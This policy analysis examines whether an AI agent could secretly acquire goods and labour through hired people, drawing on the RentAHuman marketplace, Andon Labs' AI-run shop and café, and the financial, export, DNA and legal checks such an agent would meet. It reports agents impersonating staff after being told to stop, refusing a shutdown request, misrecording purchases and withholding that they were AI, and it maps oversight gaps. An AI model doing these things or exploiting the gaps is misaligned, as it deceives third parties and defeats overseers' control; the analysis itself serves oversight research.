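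The figures for agents' share of the market, a third in February and 9 per cent in May, are not directly comparable, because the first counts listings by the channel they came through and the second counts them by label. In February RentAHuman labelled 300 of its 303 listings as human, including all 99 that had arrived through software channels. The labels may have become more accurate since then, but they could still miss many agents. Use by agents may also have dropped after the initial excitement. Within the first two weeks, the share of listings coming through software channels fell to 24 per cent after launch week.

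The 72 listings labelled as coming from an agent or bot were posted under only 20 displayed names, and one name accounted for half of the listings, so a single company or hobbyist could considerably change the overall results. Requesters had cancelled 404 of the 779 listings before YeckehZaare collected them, so the study describes what requesters asked for, not what anyone did.

RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, also attributes most of the activity to people, telling the Spanish newspaper El País that "most listings are posted by humans who run or use agents" (Pérez Colomé, 2026). That article, *Hire a human*, describes a man who earned $70 for standing in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job." A Hungarian artist who wanted to try the site had ordered the sign. According to Futurism, holding signs in public had become the site's most typical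 job within weeks of its launch. Photographs of these people have helped to publicise the idea of AI employers, but they are weak evidence that an AI did the hiring.

### What the listings asked for

Just under half of the 779 listings in May required some action in the physical world. The share was 75 per cent for listings labelled as posted by an agent or bot and 45 per cent for those labelled as posted by a human. The difference would make sense because an agent can do much online work itself and would mainly need help with the rest. But 30 of the 72 agent-labelled listings were for research fieldwork, many of the 72 were posted by someone who had also posted others among them, and YeckehZaare chose the main comparison after seeing the data. He rightly treats the pattern as a hypothesis to test on new listings.

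The February study found far fewer physical jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar say that 14 of the 303 listings required someone to be at a particular place. They give this as 8.3 per cent, but 14 out of 303 is 4.6 per cent, and 8.3 per cent would be about 25 listings. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap between February and May. A job that a worker can do in any town counts as physical in YeckehZaare's study, but Mehta and Deshkumar would treat it as remote if the listing named no place.

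More than half of the agent-labelled listings required a photograph as proof, compared with about a third of the human-labelled ones. A photograph is cheaper than the on-site inspection that the buyers of the New Jersey chips demanded, but easier to fake.

Nearly a third of all listings in May asked workers to prove their identity. The workers had no reliable way to learn who was hiring them, or whether it was a person. If something went wrong, an investigator might find the worker but not whoever hired them, as with some of the people who hosted laptops for the North Koreans.

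Most of the jobs are short and simple. Someone in Porto earned €9 for walking in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and recording a video. Liteplo says the site is focusing on tasks that anyone can do, although people also post skilled work such as photography, security audits and software testing. An agent could hire someone there to collect a parcel or photograph a building. Skilled work would be harder to supervise, because the agent would have to judge it from pictures.

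### A shop in San Francisco

The marketplace studies cover only the advertisements. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, has let agents go further and manage the people they hire. It started in about 2025 by having an agent run a vending machine at the office of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic reported that the agent was good at finding suppliers. When someone asked for a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, for example, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. But it made too many mistakes to run the business well.

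For its next trial, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop and told an agent called Luna to open it and make a profit. The company gave Luna about $100,000, a company card and internet access. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ran the shop through security cameras, email, phone and the card. It chose the name, stock, prices and opening hours, and commissioned an artist to paint a mural. Andon Market opened in April 2026, selling books, candles, prints and games.

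Andon Labs says that Luna concluded on its own that the shop needed staff. Luna advertised on the job site Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports two full-time employees. Pirate Wires' *The first human fired by AI* mentions three hires, one of whom worked part-time, so both counts could be right.

Luna did not tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It said that mentioning this in the advertisement "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants", according to RetailWire, which suggests that the omission may have been unethical. Unlike GPT-4 in 2023, Luna seems to have been willing to say that it was an AI when asked, but applicants are unlikely to ask unless something makes them suspicious. One of those hired said he had been wary because of AI scams but took the job anyway, Moneywise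 reports. Nobody has tested Luna's claim that disclosure would deter good applicants.

Luna began making mistakes before the shop opened. It scheduled no one to work on the first day, according to SFist's *New boutique in SF's Cow Hollow is completely run by AI* (2026). RetailWire adds that Luna tried to hire a painter from Afghanistan, told people the shop sold tea when it didn't, and booked an early-morning internet installation without checking that anyone could let the installer in. Luna also placed large orders that the shop didn't need. It expected to make a profit within three months, which the founders doubted, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, and the shop had still not made one as of August.

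Luna was a lax manager as well. One employee told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and that his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity". Another arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training, but it had lost track of the attendance policy it had written months earlier. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still suitable. People at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, thought that a human manager would probably have acted much sooner.

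Lateness is easy to see on a security camera. An agent that takes months to deal with it would probably struggle even more with a technician who was quietly doing poor work. But Luna is only one agent, and its weaknesses as a manager may not last long, because newer models have overtaken the one it was built on and Andon Labs plans to replace models as better ones appear.

### A café in Stockholm

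About two weeks after the shop opened, Andon Labs started a café in Stockholm run by another agent, Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. After Andon Labs sent it the lease, Mona drew up a prioritised list of tasks that included registration as a food business, approvals from the landlord and the deadline for a $13,000 deposit, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. It arranged permits and utility contracts, found suppliers, and within days had advertised for staff and begun to screen applicants. It rejected those it judged to lack experience with speciality coffee and hired two baristas, whom it manages through the workplace messaging service Slack.

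The café's applicants may have known more about their prospective employer than the shop's applicants did. According to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, one barista saw the advertisement on 1 April and took it for a joke, which suggests that the advertisement hinted at the unusual employer. He accepted the job after a half-hour interview with the AI, and he thinks the pay is good. Mona has also messaged staff outside working hours, a more sensitive matter in Sweden than in many countries, though Petersson says the café passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities.

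In its first two weeks, the café took in 44,000 kronor, about $4,660. During that time Mona negotiated two unusual deals, together worth more than a quarter of that amount. A customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. An agent that can negotiate deals like these with strangers can presumably also negotiate with a supplier to buy a machine.

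Mona was much worse at ordering what the café needed. It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested that the staff cook them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put its odder purchases, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves, on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame. Mona also missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times. One emergency delivery arrived at five in the morning, and a barista had to come in on his day off to receive it.

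The staff could see at once that eggs were useless without a stove, but Mona had to be told. An agent buying laboratory equipment might make a similar mistake and would depend on its helpers to point it out. A helper who believed the order was for an ordinary business would have every reason to do so, but might then start to wonder what the business was for.

By May, less than $5,000 remained of a budget of more than $21,000, although much of the money had gone on one-off costs, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona, AI manager running Stockholm coffee shop*. The novelty seems to have worn off by the autumn. Tuutti (2026) reported in November, in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days running the AI costs at least as much as the café takes in. Both businesses have depended on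 money that people gave them at the start, and neither has so far earned enough for its agent to expand.

### What people arranged for the agents

Petersson has described the businesses as having no human "decision-makers". This is too strong, at least for the shop, where Andon Labs' staff approve significant purchases and prompted the dismissal. A post in Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, says more modestly that the agent makes most decisions without people but asks "the Board" when it gets stuck.

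In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) recommend distinguishing an AI model from the software around it, the setting it works in and the people who give it authority. An agent's success may depend as much on the last three as on the model. For Andon Labs' two businesses, the division is roughly as follows.

| Step | The agent's part | People's part |
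|---|---|---|
| Premises | Worked through the café's lease and its deadlines | Signed both leases |
| Money | Spent the budget and negotiated with suppliers | Supplied the money and approved significant purchases at the shop |
| Permits | Applied for the café's permits | Provided the company behind the applications and decided whether to grant them |
| Hiring | Wrote the advertisements, interviewed applicants and chose the staff | Became the legal employer and guaranteed the pay |
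| Dismissal | Recommended it after a reminder | Reminded the agent of its policy, reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the worker |
| Daily work | Ordered stock and sent instructions | Received deliveries, made coffee and served customers |

The agents did most of the searching, writing and negotiating, while people supplied the legal standing. Andon Labs formally employs everyone at both businesses so that, in its words, "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone". This was a responsible way to run the trials, but it meant they did not test whether an agent could employ anyone by itself. The landlords, job sites and suppliers were dealing with a registered company whose founders give interviews. An AI system acting against its developer's wishes would have to find someone else to supply that legal standing, and that person would take a considerable risk.

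The trials also provide little evidence about secrecy. Reporters wrote about both businesses within weeks, Andon Labs could read the agents' messages, and the workers soon knew what they were working for. The trials show that people will take instructions from software when the job is legal, the pay is guaranteed and a real company backs the work, but not that the same people would have worked for a hidden employer or agreed to a suspicious purchase.

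### Acts that nobody approved

Most of the bad purchases were within the agents' authority. Nobody had forbidden Mona to buy 6,000 napkins, for example. Its emails to Stockholm's alcohol licensing department are more worrying, because it wrote them in the name of an Andon Labs employee. Mona reasoned that officials would reply faster to a human name. After Andon Labs told it to stop, Mona did it again in another employee's name.

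Mona was only trying to speed up a permit, and nothing suggests that it was hiding from its owners. The incident still matters because Mona disobeyed a clear human instruction while pursuing an ordinary business goal. A simple identity check might not have exposed the deception, because an official who looked up the name would have found a real company employee, but a phone call to that employee could have exposed it immediately.

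Mona also sent the police a sketch it had made up with its application for a seating permit. Simon Willison, a software developer writing about the case in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026), objected that such experiments take up the time of people who never agreed to take part. In this case, officials and suppliers had to deal with the agent's mistakes.

Another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, had to buy supplies for a conference held by Fortune magazine in June 2026. About 25 of the magazine's staff tried to break it beforehand. Vendo refused requests for firearms and marijuana, and it rejected a letter forged on hotel notepaper to look like official approval. It also refused when someone asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a person. Lichtenberg reports that this last refusal gave Petersson pause. The refusal may have been sensible, since the staff had been trying to trick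 Vendo and it had little reason to believe the request was genuine. Even so, an agent that can't tell a legitimate order to stop from a prank will be difficult to control.

Vendo also kept poor records. When dozens of requests arrived at once, it recorded items as obtained when they were not, and then ordered everything the night before the conference. Anyone investigating an agent's purchases would need to compare its notes with the suppliers' invoices, as inspectors did in Iraq.

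On RentAHuman, an account named "Cursor Agent" posted seven listings for software and design work, apparently from inside a programming tool. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that such a tool might hire people without the developer noticing. They have no proof that this happened here, and the developer may have asked for the help. If the developer didn't ask, the first sign would probably have been a charge on their account or finished work from a stranger.

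In October 2026, Fortune reported that an OpenAI model had spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet without permission. Luna and Mona often spent unwisely, but from budgets that people had given them. Spending without permission is closer to what an AI system would have to do to acquire things against its user's wishes. Such a system would also need to turn the money into goods or labour, and only 13 of the 303 RentAHuman listings in February quoted a price in cryptocurrency. Neither the marketplace studies nor the Andon Labs trials document an agent hiring a person with money it had no right to spend.

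## December 2026: the checks that an AI buying through people would meet

An AI agent with money would have to deal with companies that check their customers. Most of these checks are meant to identify a responsible person, and legislators designed hardly any of them with AI in mind. The checks could still expose an AI principal if the person identified can't explain who wanted the goods.

### The company that runs the model

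The company that runs an AI model can notice a suspicious purchase before any seller does, because the model's plans and messages pass through the company's computers. Customers often need little more than an email address and a working payment card to sign up, and the company then decides for itself what to look for. Neither US federal law nor British law generally requires it to monitor its customers. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

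This kind of monitoring has exposed a hidden human principal at least once. According to Krook, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese hackers had got round Claude's safeguards and used it against about thirty targets, succeeding in a small number of cases. Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's identification of the hackers. The hackers were stealing data and did not need anyone to receive goods, but a buyer who used a hosted model to write to suppliers would leave the same kind of record.

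If the AI is acting against its developer, there may be no customer account to suspend, and the developer has to watch its own systems. OpenAI has published a description of how it monitors its internal coding agents for misalignment. Andon Labs could tell its agent Mona to stop using employees' names because it could read Mona's emails.

The logs may also become evidence later. In 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat records for a copyright case, and Krook expects courts to use such records when a user has told an agent to commit a crime.

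### Bank accounts and agent payments

Banks in the United States, the EU and Britain must by law identify their customers. American banks collect a name, address, date of birth and identification number from anyone who opens an account. Since 2018 they have also had to ask companies who their owners are. An AI can't meet these requirements in its own name, so any bank account it uses has to belong to a person or a company.

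Firms that exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money must identify their customers too. Since December 2024, EU rules have required them to send details of the payer and the payee with each transfer. A US law passed in July 2025 puts issuers of stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to the value of ordinary money) under the country's anti-money-laundering rules by January 2027. The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority began work in July 2025, and a single set of rules will apply across the EU from July 2027.

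Bank reports have helped to expose procurement networks, but mostly after an official tip, as in the French and Canadian cases.

Payment companies have started to build voluntary checks specifically for AI agents. Mastercard's scheme, announced in April 2025, requires agents to register before they can pay. Google followed in September with a protocol in which the user signs a "mandate", a tamper-resistant record of what the agent may buy. Visa's version, announced in October, lets a shop check a digital signature showing that Visa has approved the agent.

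A signed mandate would help most when an agent exceeds its instructions. A user who authorised a $200 printer but was billed for a $20,000 machine could prove that the order exceeded the mandate, and the shop might be able to refuse the order before charging for it. The schemes offer much less protection against an agent whose operator never joined them. They are also too new to have a published record of exposing anyone.

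Some scholars would go further and give every agent an identity number. Krook objects that a user could respond to a penalty by starting a new agent with a new number. He finds more promise in a proposal by the legal scholars Arbel, Salib and Goldstein, who would group all of a person's agents in an "algorithmic corporation" with a named human behind it. The corporation could sign contracts and hold money, so a court could fine it. This would tell the seller who is responsible, provided the seller asked for the registration and someone had checked the name on it.

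### Company registration and ownership

In 1986 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a company that replaced its staff with machines, let computers make its decisions and bought back its own shares until nobody owned it. *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a JURIST commentary that recounts his argument, says outsiders would hardly notice the change. Company registers are meant to prevent this by recording the people in charge.

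Britain has tightened its register the most. A British company must have at least one human director, and it must name anyone who holds more than 25 per cent of its shares or otherwise controls it. Since 18 November 2025, new directors have had to prove their identity to Companies House, the registrar. Existing directors had a year to do the same, and people who control companies must also prove their identity. To get a British company, an AI would therefore need a real person willing to show identity documents.

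EU countries must also keep registers of beneficial owners. The EU's Court of Justice struck down unrestricted public access in November 2022 to protect owners' privacy. Newer rules, which countries had to put into national law by July 2026, let people with a legitimate interest search the registers. They include journalists and businesses that want to avoid money laundering before dealing with a company, so a cautious supplier could look up a new customer.

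The United States, by contrast, no longer requires American companies to report their beneficial owners. When Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021, it found that most or all states did not collect the names of beneficial owners, and it required companies to report them to the Treasury. Reporting began in January 2024, but the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026. It will also delete the information Americans have already filed, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026).

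The rule took effect on 14 August. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, only certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States still have to report, and they report only their foreign owners.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury argues that the change spares millions of law-abiding business owners a burden "without compromising our national security". The burden was real, but the claim about national security is doubtful, because American front companies appear in several of the recent cases. They include the shell companies that the Wangs set up and the Florida estate agency that bought AI chips. Investigators can still ask a company's bank who owns the company, but they have to know which bank it uses. Suppliers have lost less, because they never had access to the federal database.

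Ownership records have so far been more useful for linking companies, as with Pegasus and its successors, than for raising suspicion in the first place. The American database had little time to show results, because courts suspended the reporting requirement for part of its first fifteen months.

### Labour platforms

Tax rules in the EU since 2023 and in Britain since 2024 require platforms for hiring people to collect workers' details and report their earnings. In the United States, businesses generally have to report payments to contractors above a certain amount. RentAHuman also filters workers by country. When the Iranian lawyer signed up, he saw a message that paid jobs were not available in his country.

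These rules identify the worker but not the hirer. An AI agent has no legal identity, so when it posts a job, the other party to the contract must be the developer, the account holder or the platform. JURIST points out that the law has not settled which. The site handles payments by ordinary card and bank transfer, so there is usually an account holder for investigators to find. Screening rules like those the February study tested are voluntary.

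Employment law may eventually require someone to be identified as the employer when an AI directs people's work. JURIST's commentary argues that the more exactly an algorithm specifies the work, the stronger the case that the worker is an employee. An employee must have an employer, who has to register for payroll taxes and can be sued for unpaid wages. But courts disagree even about Uber drivers. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that they were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage, while an appeals court in Amsterdam reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026.

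The EU's directive on platform work, which member countries had to adopt by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. It protects workers from automated management, but it does not require a platform to identify who is behind each job. No published case shows a labour platform exposing an AI as the principal behind a job.

### Rented computing

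An AI that wanted to run more copies of itself could rent computers instead of buying chips, and the cloud company would then do any checking. The company's own policy mostly determines what a customer has to show. Large customers usually sign contracts and pass credit checks, while small ones may need only a payment card.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to check the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would have had to establish each customer's beneficial owner and report any customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule by the end of 2025. The EU and Britain have no general identity rule for cloud customers either. But an EU regulation that took effect in August 2026 lets investigators in one member country order a cloud company in another to hand over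 a customer's details, which should make it quicker to trace an account once somebody suspects it.

A cloud company can also watch how customers use its machines. Krook cites an agent that began mining cryptocurrency while researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, were training it. Nobody had asked it to, and its task didn't require it. The researchers found out because a firewall flagged unusual activity on the training servers. This is one of the few documented cases in which a technical check caught an AI acquiring resources for itself, though it happened on its developer's own computers. The same activity in a paying customer's account might have looked normal.

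### Suppliers and export licences

Export licensing is law in the United States, the EU and Britain, and its end-user statements make it more demanding than most of the other checks. The EU updated its list of dual-use goods in November 2025, adding items such as quantum computing equipment. For some goods, suppliers and officials can also visit the buyer's premises or check a licence with the regulator that issued it.

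The evidence for this check is better than for most of the others. Officials in the UAE stopped the inverter order, and Supermicro's compliance staff delayed shipments, because both checked the buyer's story.

Export licences don't help when the goods stay in one country, as they did in Aum Shinrikyo's case. Since 2021 an EU regulation has required sellers of certain chemicals that could be used in explosives to report suspicious orders, including domestic ones, to the authorities within 24 hours, and Britain has a similar duty. If Japan had had such a rule for the chemicals Aum bought, the dealers would have had a reason to call the police and would have known whom to contact. No equivalent rule covers ordinary tools and machines, and one would be hard to justify because nearly all the reports would concern honest customers.

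### DNA orders

A company that makes synthetic DNA can learn more from an order than most sellers can, because the customer sends the genetic sequence it wants. The company can compare that sequence with those of dangerous organisms before making anything. This screening began as a voluntary industry effort. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* traces it partly to 2006, when a supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequately vetting the buyer.

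Standards for checking customers have since become more similar. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* reports that under recent American, British and international rules alike, a supplier should verify every customer's identity. If an order contains a "sequence of concern", which could help someone make a dangerous biological agent, the supplier should also establish that the customer is legitimate and has a legitimate use for the sequence. A human proxy could produce a passport, but would struggle to explain the research if they knew little about it.

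On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy to replace its 2024 framework. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says those suppliers must send orders through a government-tested screening service, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must also reject jobs that such a service hasn't authorised.

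The 2024 framework relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, will now test the screening services, and the health department, with help from the agriculture department, will publish the list of approved suppliers. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

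The policy will not be fully in force until October 2027. It does not bind privately funded buyers, who carry out an estimated 25 per cent of research on human pathogens in the United States, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. The executive order behind the policy, signed in May 2025, was meant to cover these buyers too.

Only Congress can readily close that gap. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills into one law that covers every supplier. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* supports a Senate bill by Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, which would also require audits and adversarial testing. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that in June 2026 researchers and former White House officials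 called for compulsory screening in an open letter.

Screening rules differ across EU countries, and some countries have none. The European Commission's Biotech Act would harmonise them, but it was still a proposal in April 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). It would impose screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and for benchtop machines (White & Case, *EU Biotech Act*). The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's lawmakers, wants stronger controls. It recommends treating the riskiest products like the chemicals used to make illegal drugs and licensing the end users who may receive them (EESC, 2026). Licensing end users would suit the problem of hidden principals well, because somebody would have to examine the buyer before the first order.

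In guidance published in October 2024, Britain asks suppliers to verify the customer's identity for every order and to have customers update their details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. For some sequences, customers must also prove that they can legally have the material.

Screening is less consistent elsewhere. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that an international standard appeared in 2024, but no country has to adopt it. Cost is one obstacle, even though it is small per order, because suppliers that pay for checks compete with others that don't. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites an estimate of £0.95 per order for checking the legitimacy of customers who order gene-length DNA, and examines whether AI could help.

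There is no well-known public case of DNA screening exposing a hidden principal. Suppliers have reasons to keep flagged orders confidential, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence about whether screening can expose one. The new duty to report flagged orders should at least give the American government figures it could publish.

### Customs and delivery

Anyone who sends goods across a border must describe and value them for customs, and false descriptions are illegal in the EU, Britain and the United States. Officials now receive more of this information. In January 2025, Britain began requiring safety and security declarations for goods arriving from the EU. The EU extended its advance cargo data system to road and rail the same year. In August 2025, the United States ended its duty-free exemption for most parcels worth $800 or less, so small packages now require more paperwork.

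Customs officers have stopped many illicit shipments. They often acted on a tip, as at Taranto, but sometimes they compared the papers with the cargo, as the Dutch did with the steel tubes. For chips, location checks after delivery could add information that a customs form lacks.

Most deliveries within one country don't go through customs. The courier needs an address and perhaps a signature, so the people most likely to notice an odd delivery are the landlord, the neighbours and the person who signs.

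### The hired person

The person who signs for the parcel or rents the room can refuse the job, ask what it is for or report it. The AI may lie in reply, as GPT-4 did to the TaskRabbit worker, but a less convincing lie could have ended that arrangement.

Helpers seem to be much better at answering investigators' questions than at alerting them to a network. They supplied some of the best evidence against Khan's network and the New Jersey chip smugglers, but in both cases investigators seem to have approached the helper or already known about the network. Frits Veerman did come forward on his own, but with little result.

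An ordinary worker usually has no legal duty to report a strange job, but the law offers some protection and encouragement to those who do. An EU directive protects people, including the self-employed, who report certain breaches of EU law that they learn about through work. Since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act. British law protects workers who report crimes, though someone doing a single odd job may not qualify. In the United States, people who report money laundering or sanctions violations can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties if these exceed $1 million, which gives people a strong incentive to report a large smuggling scheme but none to report a $25 errand.

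Such a worker might have evidence that nobody else has. Krook considers a case in which the user has hidden their identity and the chat logs are gone, so the worker may be the only human the police can identify. If the agent told the worker that its user had asked for one thing but the agent had decided to do another, that message could be the only proof that the user did not order the crime. The worker would be very valuable as a cooperative witness, but Krook warns that the police would also have a strong incentive to find a way to hold the worker responsible.

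### What a worker must know to be guilty

Krook's analysis is based mainly on English law, under which someone who helps with a crime is guilty only if they know "the essential matters" that make it a crime. This test comes from the 1950 case of *Johnson v Youden*, and the House of Lords later approved it twice. A worker can be guilty without knowing that the act is illegal, but one who doesn't know the facts that make it illegal is an innocent agent, like Saunders's wife.

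Krook applies such rules to five scenarios, from a misaligned agent to a network of agents that hire people. For each, he asks whether the user, the AI, the developer and the worker would be liable, which gives 20 outcomes. Liability is clear in one, where the user intends the crime. In ten it depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and in the other nine there is no liability.

The nine outcomes overstate the gap somewhat, because five of them concern the AI itself, which the law can't prosecute in any scenario. The other four are among the 15 outcomes that involve a person or a company. The worker's liability is conditional in all five scenarios, so a prosecutor would have to show what the worker knew.

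English law also differs from Krook's account in two ways. Since the Serious Crime Act 2007, helping with a crime can be an offence even if nobody goes on to commit it, provided the helper believed that someone would. Krook writes that people who merely assisted escape liability if the crime never happens, but a worker who understood the plan could be guilty before the goods arrived. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the Supreme Court held that foresight is only evidence of intention. It rejected the rule Krook suggests, that a user may be liable for a larger crime than they planned if they foresaw it as possible. The ruling makes it harder to convict a user whose agent goes beyond the plan.

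To narrow the gap, Krook proposes new duties for all three human parties. It could become an offence for users to knowingly get round an AI's safeguards. Users could also face strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for risks that are common knowledge. One of his models is the Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of a dangerous animal liable for the harm it does. He also considers requiring a human to approve an agent's decisions, but doubts that anyone could review hundreds of them. Requiring approval for large purchases would be more practical, and Andon Labs already does this at its shop.

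For developers, Krook suggests judging a company's state of mind by its systems, as Australian courts can. A company that tested its agent poorly could then be found reckless even if no single employee was. He would also add strict liability for society-wide harms, and compares AI developers to chemical manufacturers, who can be liable for pollution they did not intend.

His proposals for workers are less consistent. His introduction and conclusion call for strict liability for common-knowledge risks, but his section on workers keeps the knowledge requirement and suggests that courts may come to expect reasonable care. Under that standard, a worker who agreed to receive a huge transfer of money without asking about it would be negligent.

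Krook himself sees difficulties with strict liability. Developers have not prevented all attacks on their safeguards despite two decades of research, and some are arguably trying as hard as they can, so the threat of punishment may not produce a solution. Users have a similar complaint, because an agent may never have misbehaved before.

The objection is weaker if the liability is civil. The Animals Act makes keepers pay damages but does not make them criminals. A developer or user who profits from an agent can buy insurance against its mistakes, and it seems fairer for them to pay than for the victim to. Prison without fault is much harder to defend. English courts presume that a crime requires a guilty mind unless Parliament has made clear that it does not. In 1969 the House of Lords quashed the conviction of Stephanie Sweet, a teacher who had let a farmhouse to tenants who smoked cannabis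 there without her knowledge. A landlord who unknowingly rented a room to an agent's helper would be in a similar position.

Strict criminal liability could also discourage hired workers from giving evidence. A courier who discovered after three deliveries that something was wrong would be confessing to a crime by calling the police. Krook's duty of care avoids much of this problem, since a worker who asked sensible questions would have a defence. The duty would work better still if a prompt report counted in the worker's favour.

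### Ranking the checks

The checks below are ranked by the public evidence that each has exposed a hidden principal or a front acting for one. A low rank often means that the check is new or its results are confidential, not that it would fail.

| Rank | Check | Law or voluntary in December 2026 | Best public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hired people and other insiders | Usually no duty to report; some legal protection | Informants helped trace Khan's sales to Libya; a warehouse employee helped stop a chip shipment |
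| 2 | Suppliers and export licences | Law in the US, EU and UK for controlled exports | UAE officials compared permit papers and exposed a front buying inverters |
| 3 | Banks | Law in all three | French banks' reports exposed two firms supplying Russia, after an official tip |
| 4 | Customs and delivery | Law in all three for goods crossing borders | Several seizures, many of them after a tip |
| 5 | The AI company's monitoring | Mostly voluntary; the EU requires incident reports for the most capable models | Anthropic identified hackers who were using Claude |
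| 6 | Company and ownership records | Law in the EU and UK; in the US, only for certain foreign companies | Registers linked successive front companies after the first was known |
| 7 | Rented computing | No general identity rule in the EU or UK; US rule proposed in 2024 | A firewall caught an agent mining cryptocurrency on its developer's servers |
| 8= | DNA screening | US policy for federally funded buyers, in full force from October 2027; EU law proposed; UK guidance | No well-known public case |
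| 8= | Labour platforms | Tax rules identify workers; screening of jobs is voluntary | No published case |
| 8= | Agent identity for payments | Voluntary | No published case; schemes date from 2025 |

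## How far the record carries over to an AI principal

The public record of these checks comes almost entirely from cases in which people were caught, most of them buying for governments. An AI would deal with the same sellers and banks, but its strengths and weaknesses would differ from those of human buyers, and some of these differences could make it more or less likely to be noticed.

### Eight differences

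| | Earlier principals | An AI agent | Effect on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous contacts | A few traders did most of the dealing | Can write to hundreds of people at once | Helps |
| Patience | Some bought or sold for more than a decade | Doesn't tire, but loses track of things | Helps a little |
| Trust | Old colleagues, classmates, believers | Mostly strangers | Hurts |
| Legal identity | Governments and real company directors | None of its own | Hurts |
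| Money | State budgets or members' savings | What people give it, or what it earns or takes | Hurts for now |
| Safe territory | Often a country that foreign police can't search | None for goods, though software can be copied | Mostly hurts |
| Inspecting goods | Could send its own engineers | Relies on pictures and helpers | Hurts |
| Records | Could destroy some papers and files | Leaves logs on other people's computers | Usually hurts |

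An AI's clearest advantage is the number of people it can deal with at once. Tahir could attend only one meeting at a time, whereas software can post job listings seconds apart, as it seems to have done on RentAHuman. But an AI that deals with many people may manage them poorly. Andon Labs' agent Vendo lost track of its purchases when it got busy. Each extra contact is also another person who might find an order odd.

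Patience is probably a smaller advantage. An AI agent doesn't get bored or retire, but it can forget its own decisions, as Luna did with its attendance policy. Keeping an agent running while it waits also costs money. No trial so far has tested whether an agent could keep a secret purchase going for years, as Khan's network did, so the case for this advantage is mostly theoretical.

Khan and Kejia Wang both relied partly on people they already knew. An AI agent that hires strangers has no such ties. It is safer than Khan was in one respect, because nobody can recruit the AI itself as an informant. But its helpers are as easy to approach as anyone else's, and an undercover officer could apply for the job.

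The lack of a legal identity is well documented. Luna and Mona needed Andon Labs to sign leases and employ staff for them, and North Korea's programmers needed American residents. A borrowed identity can last for years, but the police can find whoever lent it.

Libya could pay Khan at least $100 million, whereas Andon Labs' agents have depended on money from people. This lack of independent funds may be the first disadvantage to shrink, since an agent that programs well can do work that people would pay for. The agent would still need an account to receive the money, and most accounts are held in the name of a person or company.

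Territory limits what investigators can search. An American court could not reach Liu and the other defendants in China, but it could reach a machine in a rented unit in Ohio. The software is harder to locate. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly, whereas reactors, fuel and centrifuges are fairly easy to notice crossing a border. The police could therefore seize everything an AI had bought and still not know whether they had stopped the AI, a doubt similar to the one Khan's electronic designs left investigators with.

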